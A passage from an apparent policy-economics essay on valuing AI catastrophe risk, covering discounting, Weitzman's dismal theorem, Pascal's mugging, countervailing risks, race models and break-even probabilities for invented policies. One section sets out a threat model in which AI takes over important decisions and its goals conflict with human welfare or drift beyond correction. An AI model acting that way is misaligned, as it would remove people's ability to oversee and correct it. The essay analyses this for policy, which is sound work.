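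Even without discounting, the value of preventing extinction this century also depends on the risk in later centuries. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* estimates the benefit of halving all human-caused extinction risk from 2026 to 2125, with a discount rate of zero. For annual risks between about 0.07% and 1.5%, humanity gains only 35 to 49 expected years. The gain is small because the model returns the risk to its full level after 2125, so humanity is unlikely to last much longer even if it survives until then. If the risk instead ended in 2125 and humanity then lasted 1.6 million years, lowering the probability of extinction before that date by one percentage point would add 16,000 expected years. Anyone who claims an enormous value for preventing extinction this century is therefore assuming that later centuries will be much safer.

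The study is a poor guide to the monetary value of the benefit. Its text gives two ranges for the same result, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. In its model, some of the benefits also became negative at discount rates above 0.0001% a year, which makes no sense.

These choices hardly affect the invented example, where a million people die within ten years and society recovers. Even if all the deaths came at the end of the decade, a 5% annual discount rate would leave the loss at 61% of its undiscounted value. For a policy against extinction, an analyst should give one result that counts only people now alive and another that includes future generations. Readers can then see whether the case for the policy depends on a moral view they may not share.

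### The dismal theorem

Although these figures are finite, Weitzman showed that standard economic assumptions can produce an infinite one. He was writing about climate change, but his "dismal theorem" applies to any danger with no known limit to the damage.

The argument begins with the value of consumption. Let C be what people consume in the future after subtracting all damage, with today's level set at 1. Economists often describe the benefit people get from consumption, or utility, by

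U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η measures aversion to risk and is often about 2. Marginal utility, the benefit of a little extra consumption, is then C^(−η). With η = 2, it is four times today's level if consumption halves and 10,000 times if consumption falls to 1%. It has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.

Average marginal utility also depends on the probability of such a fall. Let Y be the logarithm of C, which measures growth. If Y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, terrible outcomes become rare so quickly that average marginal utility stays finite. But nobody knows the spread, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations and allow for the possibility that it is larger than their estimate.

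Averaging the bell curve over all the possible spreads produces a different curve, Student's t-distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails, which means that the probability of an extreme outcome falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse. Expected marginal utility is proportional to

∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of growth y. As y becomes very negative, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially while f(y) shrinks only as a power of y. The exponential always wins in the end, so the integral is infinite. More observations make f(y) shrink faster, but no finite number of them is enough.

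Taken literally, this means society should give up any amount of consumption today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. When η is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity, and people often summarise the theorem by saying the expected loss is infinite.

Weitzman keeps the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ, a counterpart of the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. If λ is 100, the floor is about 1% of today's level, where marginal utility is about 10,000 times what it is now. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%, and marginal utility there is about a million times today's. Making λ ten times larger therefore gives the worst outcome about a hundred times more weight. Nobody knows how to measure λ, so the answer can depend mainly on where the analyst sets the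 floor.

The invented example avoids this problem by fixing the harm at a million deaths. Suppose instead that one such catastrophe in a hundred went on to kill all 8.2 billion people. At $10 million a death, the average loss would rise from $10 trillion to about $830 trillion, nearly all of it from the one case in a hundred. (The rest of the example keeps the original $10 trillion.)

### Nordhaus's reply

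William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, accepts the mathematics but thinks it rarely applies. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simplified version of the theorem in which the probability density of very low consumption c behaves like c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite whenever k + 2 is greater than the measure of risk aversion, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. With risk aversion of 2, expected utility is finite for every positive k, but with risk aversion of 3.5 and k = 1, it is infinite.

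This does not refute Weitzman's own version, in which the logarithm of consumption has the fat tail, making near-total ruin far more likely than in Nordhaus's version. The two economists disagree about which version is more realistic, and there is no record of near-total ruin to settle the matter. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption using two databases and found that the tails did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply, but societies survived all of those collapses.

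Nordhaus's objection to unlimited marginal utility is stronger. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10⁻²⁰ or 10^(−1,000,000). In practice, societies accept tiny risks of total disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

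Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the losses they cause would be the same whatever the government did, so they would not affect the comparison between policies.

In response, Weitzman (2009) says in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that he cares more about the underlying idea than its mathematical form. Standard models of climate policy take a damage formula that economists chose for convenience and fitted to mild warming, and apply it to extreme warming. Another equally convenient formula can justify much deeper cuts in emissions, even without uncertainty. Weitzman adds that Nordhaus's own models use the same kind of utility function, so its strange behaviour in extreme cases casts doubt on their results too.

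Later evidence is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions in three widely used climate models. Results from two models did not support the theorem, while the third supported it at low discount rates. Previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. These findings justify checking for extreme outcomes, but not assuming that they always determine the answer.

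Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether the best policy depends on how rare an event the analysis includes. His example is a building code for earthquakes. Officials first plan for any earthquake with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and find that buildings should stand 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the calculation with a threshold of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the best distance stops changing, they can use it. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the answer depends on where they stop. An analyst of AI policy can do the same by raising the largest death toll in the calculation, from a million to a hundred million to everyone, and seeing whether the preferred policy changes.

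### Several catastrophes at once

If one danger with no known limit could justify unlimited spending, so could many others. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes Nordhaus's list, which includes asteroids, emerging diseases and enslavement by advanced robots. Nordhaus wrote that anyone who accepted the theorem for all of them would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied the more practical problem of several catastrophes with finite costs. They showed in 2015 that a society cannot work out which ones to prevent by applying a separate cost-benefit test to each, even if the catastrophes are unrelated. One reason is that the policies compete for the same income. Suppose people would give up 30% of their income to remove any one of four threats, and removing each would cost 25%. Each project passes on its own, but all four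 together would take people's entire income. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more, and the right choice may be to prevent some of the catastrophes and live with the others.

The benefit of removing one threat can also depend on which others remain. If two independent threats each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of survival is 25%. Removing one threat raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing the second as well raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Preventing extinction from AI is therefore worth more in a world that has already dealt with engineered pandemics.

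These effects are large because the costs and risks in the illustrations are large. In the invented example, licences cost only $60 billion, about 0.05% of a year's world output, so paying for them would barely change what society could afford to spend on pandemics. A separate 1% risk of extinction would change the value of preventing this one by only about 1%. Judging a policy on its own is a reasonable shortcut at this size, but not for a worldwide ban on advanced AI that costs several percent of output every year.

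### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some philosophers object to using expected values when the stakes are vast. The best-known version of this objection is Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger offers more. However small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet the choice with the higher expected value.

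The policy equivalent would be a rule that stopped an activity merely because someone suggested it might end humanity. Phillips-Robins replies that people should trust a claim less as it becomes more extravagant. An estimate that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, but an estimate of billions is most likely a mistake. On some models of how people should update their beliefs, the probability falls faster than the promised benefit grows, so a bigger promise has a lower expected value. This reply works well against the mugger, who offers no evidence except his word, but less well against dangers for which there is independent evidence. Extinction would also kill billions of people whether or not anyone was exaggerating the risk.

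*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to dismiss tiny probabilities altogether. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

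Any theory of how to value such gambles must therefore have one of three features:

- It is reckless. For any certain benefit, however good, it prefers an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger one.
- It is timid. At some point it refuses a slight drop in probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- It is non-transitive. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

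Beckstead and Thomas say little about the third, and most of the debate is between the first two.

Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He argues that anyone who rejects it must let choices today depend on facts that those choices cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The main problem with his view is that a reckless person must give in to the mugger whenever he promises enough. Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit. A reckless government that saw even a tiny chance of eternal life in paradise would have to put the search for it ahead of pandemics, poverty and AI.

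Recklessness also conflicts with simple rules of choice. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. The expected value is infinite, so the gamble is worth more than any prize it offers, and the player would trade whatever they won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either produces a gamble of this kind or breaks an even more basic rule. Under that rule, if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

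Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton disagree and would ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough. Smith argues that a rational decision requires only limited precision, so a person may leave out outcomes below some probability threshold. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected value can needlessly ruin themselves on gambles like the mugger's. The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

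The main difficulty for Smith's view is deciding what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas point out that "ten more years of happy life" could be a single outcome with a probability of one half, or a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability. A person who ignored tiny probabilities would ignore every one of those lives under the second description. An AI catastrophe can also happen in a million slightly different ways, so an official could remove the danger from an analysis by describing it in more detail.

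Beckstead and Thomas repair this by grouping outcomes from worst to best and giving almost no weight to the extremes at either end. Their version still has the main problem with Monton's proposal, which is that the result depends entirely on the threshold. If the threshold were 1 in 100,000, extinction with a probability just below that would count as no worse than a single injury with a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas find such timidity especially implausible for losses, since it means gambling with disasters. A government could make a possible catastrophe worse without limit, and the analysis would hardly change as long as the probability stayed below the threshold.

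Each of these positions has a drawback that many people would find unacceptable. A legislature cannot wait for philosophers to agree, but it can check whether the case for the policy depends on which position is right.

### Where AI policies fall

In the invented example's middle model, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. Nobody in this debate would call that tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely in any given year. But the reporting package removes only a tenth of the risk, so the chance that it makes the difference between catastrophe and safety is 1 in 1,000. In other cases the chance could be much smaller. For the invented policies it is as follows:

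| Invented model | Reporting package | Licences |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Middle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| High-risk | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

Most of these chances are within the range that safety policy routinely deals with. Even the smallest is more than 10¹⁶ times as large as the chance that the devil's last ticket works. The harm is also limited. Under the middle model, the reporting package prevents 1,000 expected deaths (a million divided by 1,000), and the calculation includes no future generations or infinite losses.

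Published forecasts give similar numbers. The median expert's forecasts for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply that a policy that removed a tenth of the risk would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the harm if AI progress is rapid, and a 1 in 12,500 chance if it is slow. National laws that cover most leading developers could plausibly have effects of this size, but a forecast of the danger cannot show that any particular law would.

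The chance becomes very small when a policy affects only a minor part of the problem, or when an individual is deciding whether to campaign for it. Suppose a campaigner's work raises the chance that the reporting package becomes law by one in a million. Under the middle model, the work then has a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, which amounts to preventing a thousandth of an expected death. Someone could still make the work look more important than anything else by replacing the million deaths with extinction and counting 10²⁹ future people. That argument depends on who is right in the dispute between Wilkinson and Monton. It also depends on knowing that the campaign does not make things worse, and an estimate of one in a billion is rarely accurate enough to show that.

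The case for ignoring small probabilities is also a weaker objection to policies than it first appears. Smith and Monton would ignore very unlikely outcomes. In the middle model, the reporting package lowers the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. Both figures are far above any threshold they would need to escape Pascal's mugger, so an analyst who follows them should count the catastrophe in full with and without the policy. The analyst can ignore the package's benefit only if the threshold applies to the change in probability. That is a separate and more demanding rule, and it could let a government ignore a long series of small increases in danger because each was small.

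An analyst can avoid most of the dispute over a particular policy by repeating the calculation while counting only people now alive, treating the loss as finite, and leaving out any route to catastrophe less likely than a stated threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. If the policy is still worthwhile, its supporters do not need to defend recklessness. If it is worthwhile only when the calculation includes the tiniest probabilities and the largest future populations, they should say so, because many reasonable people will reject an argument that depends on them.

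Governments usually adopt several policies, which together are more likely to prevent a catastrophe than any one alone. Suppose ten policies each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they cut a 1% risk to 0.35% (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35), so the chance that they prevent the catastrophe is about 1 in 150, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the first policy alone. Lawmakers who ignored differences below 1 in 500 would reject each policy on its own but accept all ten in a single bill. Whether the risk counts should not depend on how lawmakers package their proposals, which is a strong reason not to apply a threshold to policies one at a time.

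For someone who simply adds up expected losses, grouping the policies does not strengthen the case for them. The ten policies together remove 0.65 percentage points of risk, not the 1 point that ten separate estimates would suggest, because each has less risk left to reduce. The tenth removes only about 0.04 points, so it may not be worth having if it costs as much as the first. A portfolio can therefore have a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and still contain policies that should be dropped.

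The exception is when policies depend on each other. Reports about dangerous systems may achieve little if no regulator can act on them, and a regulator with the power to stop a system may not know when to use that power without such reports. Either measure could appear worthless if tested alone, so the analyst has to estimate how much the pair reduces risk and compare that with the cost of both.

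## Estimating what the policy changes, costs and makes worse

Even when people agree on the probability and the harm, they still need to estimate how much of the risk a policy would remove, which is often harder than estimating the risk itself. The risk reduction Δp is the baseline risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the policy removes, so errors in either estimate affect Δp. The fraction can also be negative, because a policy may make a catastrophe more likely.

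Past regulation is a limited guide, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without a rule. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Wiener (1998) is almost sure that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm, but he admits that this is hard to test because a researcher would have to model a different regulatory history. The comparison is even harder for an AI catastrophe, which has not happened under any set of rules.

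### What developers would do anyway

The baseline is a forecast of what would happen over the whole period without the policy. For AI, this forecast is disputed. Customers do not want software that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so developers work to make their systems controllable whether or not a law requires it. If that work would prevent most catastrophes, making it compulsory would change little.

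Others expect competition to keep investment in safety too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which every company invests less than it would prefer, yet none gains on its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that managers of AI start-ups probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about rare liabilities.

Companies have much stronger commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice than to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. Commercial safety work is therefore likely to reduce everyday failures more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe, though some of it, such as making systems follow instructions, should help with both.

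The baseline also changes with events. In late September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The economist Gan (2026) reports in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that they promised several layers of controls and audits but face no penalties for falling short. A new audit law would now help only by covering companies that did not sign or by making the six keep promises they would otherwise break.

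When people disagree about the baseline, an analyst can calculate Δp twice, once assuming that companies keep their commitments and once assuming that competition erodes them. If a policy is worthwhile only in the second case, its supporters need evidence that competition will erode the commitments.

### From the rule to the risk

A rule prevents harm only if it changes what people do. An analyst can lay out the chain of steps from the rule to the risk and give each step a probability, as Carlsmith did for the steps to catastrophe. In the invented example, the reporting package removes a tenth of the risk. The table shows one chain, also invented, that produces this figure. Its probabilities together give the chance that the package would prevent a catastrophe that would happen under existing law.

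| Invented link | Probability |
|---|---|
| The dangerous system belongs to a developer that the package covers | 80% |
| The developer sees warning signs early enough | 50% |
| The developer reports them accurately | 50% |
| The regulator acts on the report and prevents the catastrophe | 50% |
| All four links (the product) | 10% |

Modest disagreements about the links lead to a large disagreement about the result. Someone who gave 70% to each of the last three links would conclude that the package removes 27% of the risk, while someone who gave each 30% would conclude that it removes 2%. With the middle model's baseline risk of 1%, Δp would be 0.27 percentage points for the first person and 0.02 for the second.

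The chain also shows what evidence would help. Inspectors could check how accurately developers report by comparing a sample of reports with the developers' own records. Nobody can check this way whether a regulator would stop a catastrophe, but exercises and smaller incidents would provide some evidence. Lawmakers can also use the chain to improve the policy. If stronger powers for the regulator raised the last link from 50% to 75%, the package would remove 15% of the risk.

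The 50% in the second link must refer to problems that the developer's ordinary safety work misses or leaves unfixed, because the chain starts from a catastrophe that this work failed to prevent. A success rate taken from routine product tests would probably be too high. The baseline risk must also account for ordinary safety work. If an adviser's 1% estimate ignored work that would have prevented half of the catastrophes, the true baseline would be 0.5%, and the package would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk instead of 0.1.

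A single chain can also understate the benefit. A developer that knows it must report warning signs might build a safer system, so that no regulator has to act. The analyst should add such routes without counting the same prevented catastrophe twice.

### Compliance, delay and liberty

The most visible cost is compliance, which includes safety staff, tests, secure facilities and the regulator's budget. Only spending beyond the baseline counts, which excludes tests that a company would have run anyway. Fines need separate treatment because the government receives what the company loses.

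Forgone benefits are harder to see because the people who lose them may never find out. A patient whose treatment arrives too late seldom knows that a rule delayed it. A policy might delay a useful medicine or a more productive way of working, or prevent it from ever appearing. A six-month licensing delay loses about six months of benefits, whereas a permanent ban loses all of them.

Limits on liberty have no market price. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 book review by the legal scholar Esty, describes two ways of handling such values. A "hard" approach gives everything a monetary value and bases the decision on the total, while a "soft" approach uses the comparison of costs and benefits as a guide and leaves some judgements to politics. The soft approach suits liberty better. An analyst can state who would need permission, for what, and how they could appeal, and leave lawmakers to decide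 whether the risk reduction justifies those limits. Licensing a few large companies might cost as much as monitoring everyone's computers, but the monitoring would restrict far more people.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Society would lose the most benefits by giving up advanced AI altogether. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk society should accept to gain those benefits. His working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), sets out two models.

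In the first, society chooses how many years to use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which any survivors keep the higher consumption forever. Using the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

Here δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they would lose more by dying.

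If δ is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem. With η = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and v rises slowly, so society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With η = 2, v rises much faster, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, society should not use the AI at all with either value of η, because δ × v starts at 12% (2% × 6), which is already above the 10% at which society should stop. Jones made up both values of δ to show how sensitive the answer is to it.

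With his second model, he asks how large a one-off risk of extinction society should accept to have the AI at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They assume that any extinction would be immediate, and they discount the future by 3% a year.

| Model | What AI changes | Acceptable risk, η about 1 | Acceptable risk, η = 2 |
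|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% |
| Jones | Growth rises and the death rate halves | 57% | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year | 45% | 0.001% |

The two models give similar answers when η is about 1, but when η is 2 and AI changes only growth, their answers differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Most of that gap comes from how each model measures utility. When η is 2, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. In Jones's model, people today are at six sevenths of that limit, so growth can still improve their lives noticeably. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Working backwards from their results gives a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts people at 99.998% of the limit, so even very fast growth can add almost nothing.

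That starting level also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion at the American level of consumption. Jones's figure of 6 years is much closer to what people pay for safety, so his 4.9% is the better guide for η = 2.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, with η = 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year and would return to its original level in about seven years. The estimate also assumes that the sacrifice removes the risk completely, which no existing safety programme can guarantee.

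The two models also differ on whether safety and growth conflict. Growiec and Prettner assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back. If so, a rule that keeps humans in charge would prevent most of that growth. Jones doesn't assume this, and if he is right not to, the same rule might reduce growth only slightly.

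Better medicine changes Jones's results more than growth does. If AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk with η = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Under the same assumption, each year of delay would mean about 41 million more deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people, the same as the expected toll of a 0.5% chance of extinction that year. A one-year delay would therefore have to lower the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point to prevent more deaths than it caused among people now alive. If the medical gains were smaller, a smaller reduction would be enough.

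Jones's models compare using AI with not using it, and he notes that they leave out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk falls. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends his work to include a pause, which makes it more relevant to policies that delay or restrict AI without banning it. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error in its original table of optimal pauses and showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

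### Trading one risk for another

Some policies create new dangers. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) call the danger a rule is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger the rule adds a "countervailing risk". They sort countervailing risks by the kind of harm and by who bears it.

| | Falls on the same people | Falls on different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
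| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

American fuel-economy standards, one of the cases in the book, had several such effects. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drove more. The standards made new cars more expensive, so people kept their old ones longer. Both responses offset some of the fuel savings. Carmakers also made cars smaller, which made people more likely to die in crashes.

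A policy can be worth adopting even if it creates a countervailing risk. By 1997, passenger airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to official figures that Wiener cites. He would look for the largest net reduction in risk, rather than ban every measure with side effects or ignore those effects. A better design can sometimes reduce both risks, as an airbag would if it protected adults without endangering children.

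For AI, the most discussed countervailing risk is displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to developers or countries that the policy does not reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation is hard to apply beyond a country's borders, and that critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, already warn of losing ground to competitors. A catastrophe that started abroad could still kill people in the country that passed the law, so displacement offsets the policy's benefit. Displacement also comes up in the dispute over restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download. The invented example leaves displacement out for now.

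Suppose a rule removes a risk R at home by stopping some activity. If a share d of that activity moves elsewhere and is k times as dangerous there, the net reduction is

R × (1 − d × k)

If 30% of the activity moves and becomes twice as dangerous, 40% of the benefit remains. If the share that moves (d) multiplied by its relative danger after moving (k) is more than 1, the rule increases the total risk. The analyst should count only activity that moves because of the rule. A foreign laboratory that was going to build the system anyway is part of the baseline. Wiener makes the same point about workers who remove asbestos, whose added risk is the difference between the risk of that job and the risk of the job they would otherwise have had.

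False assurance is another way for a safety rule to backfire, because people may trust a system more once it has passed a test. Growiec and Prettner provide a useful way to see this. They divide the path to catastrophe into four probabilities:

- p₁, that AI capable of replacing all human labour arrives;
- p₂, that it then takes over important decisions;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start;
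- p₄, that its goals are good at first but go wrong later and nobody can correct them.

The probability of catastrophe is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. With invented values of 50%, 50%, 20% and 10% for p₁ to p₄, the risk is 7%. A compulsory test that halved p₃ would lower it to 4.75%. But if people handed over decisions more readily because of the certificate, so that p₂ rose from 50% to 80%, the risk would be 7.6%, higher than without the test. A test that works can therefore increase the risk if people rely on it for more than it measures.

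A policy can also do harm by concentrating power. Licences that only a few companies can afford, or a single national project, may make AI easier to supervise but give a small group great influence over the economy and politics. This harm belongs in H even if the policy lowers the risk of an accident.

Regulators can miss such effects for reasons Graham and Wiener identified in environmental policy. People who bear a countervailing risk may have no say in the decision, and the law may require an agency to consider only the risk it targets. An AI safety agency might not be required to consider patients waiting for medicines or laboratories abroad. Esty finds Graham and Wiener's main advice, to "treat the whole patient", too abstract, and prefers a small central group of experts with authority across agencies. Such a group would be better placed to compare the risks, though it would still need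 estimates of them.

### How rules change a race

Rules also change what developers gain by hurrying. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed and the race becomes more dangerous.

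When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though it has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This critical number also affects whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but when there are few, the danger can fall because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few firms. To know which case applies, a regulator would need to know what the firms expect to gain from AGI, and they have little reason to report this honestly.

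Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, credible commitments to caution and a careful public project can each help in some circumstances. Mergers would also concentrate power, so reducing the risk of catastrophe would not be enough to justify them.

Gan estimates outcomes for a similar race between three companies. At full speed, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research, set at the level best for the three companies together, lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Requiring each company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, cuts that chance only to 53.6%. If just one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

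These figures depend on an assumption about how well safety measures work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that a regime of outside safety assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match that estimate. The 4.1% figure comes from applying the same judgement to a much longer delay, so it is not separate evidence that delay works. In the model, each extra month of safety research lowers all later danger by about 8% but also adds a month in which dangerous systems are in use. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

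Timing can also change a policy's effect. If a ban on training larger systems took effect in a year, a developer could gain by rushing to finish its largest system before then. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a related problem with inspections, which slow the race during development but make its final "breakout" stage less stable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause while their systems are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race once the gap is larger. Under one of its assumptions about how the danger grows, racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can improve their systems. The same rule might therefore need little enforcement if adopted early but a great deal if adopted a few years later.

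### When speculative harms cancel out

One reply to the argument from catastrophe is that regulation might also cause a catastrophe, for example by letting a reckless rival take the lead. On this view, the two dangers cancel out because nobody can measure either, so governments should consider only ordinary costs.

Two speculative harms cancel out only if multiplying each one's probability by its size gives the same result, and being uncertain about both harms doesn't make those results equal. Suppose, with invented figures, that inaction has between a 0.01% and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that action has between a 0.001% and a 1% chance of causing an equally bad one. Both ranges are very wide, but if the two chances rise and fall in proportion, inaction is always ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

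Treating the harms as equal makes sense when there is no evidence to tell them apart. Someone who hands Pascal's mugger a wallet has no more reason to expect a vast reward than a vast punishment. With most AI policies, there is at least some evidence. For instance, displacement exactly cancels a rule's benefit only if d × k equals 1, and people can study how easily developers move and what safeguards they would face elsewhere.

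Critics who argue that a rule will push AI developers abroad also have to use the same estimate of the danger there as at home. If they think an AI catastrophe is almost impossible at home, they need a reason to think it likely abroad. Without one, the expected harm from displacement is tiny too. Supporters of the rule, in turn, cannot dismiss displacement as speculation while relying on an equally uncertain chain of events to show that AI is dangerous.

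Experience with older rules gives some reason to expect a net benefit. Whipple accepts in *Redistributing Risk* that many safety measures, and perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk elsewhere. Wiener adds that some claims about countervailing risks are no doubt exaggerated. But their evidence comes from areas such as cars, pesticides and medicines, and AI developers may be able to relocate more easily than companies in those industries and gain more from being first. For a simple reporting rule, which gives developers little reason to leave, the burden of proof should fall on those who say it would backfire. A cap on computing power needs closer examination, because the race model gives a specific reason why it might backfire.

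Other downsides of the policy do not depend on how dangerous AI is. Compliance costs the same, medicines are delayed as long, and people lose as much liberty whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 0.01%. If the danger turns out to be small, the policy has less benefit to weigh against these downsides.

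## Comparing expected losses and finding the break-even point

A policy's benefit grows with the danger, but most of its costs do not, so at some level of danger the benefit equals the costs. An analyst can calculate that level without first determining how large the danger is.

### Working the invented example

In the invented example, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The reporting package removes a tenth of the risk at a net cost of $1 billion, and licences remove half of it for $60 billion. The total expected loss under each option is the remaining probability times $10 trillion, plus the cost of the policy. Under the middle model, licences leave a probability of 0.5%, so the total is $50 billion + $60 billion = $110 billion. The other totals, in billions of dollars, are:

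| Invented model | Probability | No new rule | Reporting package | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.01% | 1 | 1.9 | 60.5 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 | 91 | 110 |
| High-risk | 10% | 1,000 | 901 | 560 |

Existing law is best if the low-risk adviser is right, the package if the middle adviser is right, and licences if the high-risk adviser is right. To find where the answer changes, the analyst calculates the break-even probability p* for each pair of options:

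p* = extra cost ÷ (extra fraction of the risk removed × L)

This gives three thresholds:

- The package beats no new rule above 1 ÷ (0.1 × 10,000) = 0.1%.
- Licences beat no new rule above 60 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000) = 1.2%.
- Licences beat the package above 59 ÷ (0.4 × 10,000) = 1.475%, or about 1.5%.

If the probability of the harm is between 1.2% and 1.5%, licences lower the total loss compared with existing law, but the package lowers it more. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on the three models gave an average probability of 1.3%. At that probability, licences lower the loss by about $5 billion and the package lowers it by about $12 billion. If the three models are equally likely, the average is 3.7% and licences are clearly the best option.

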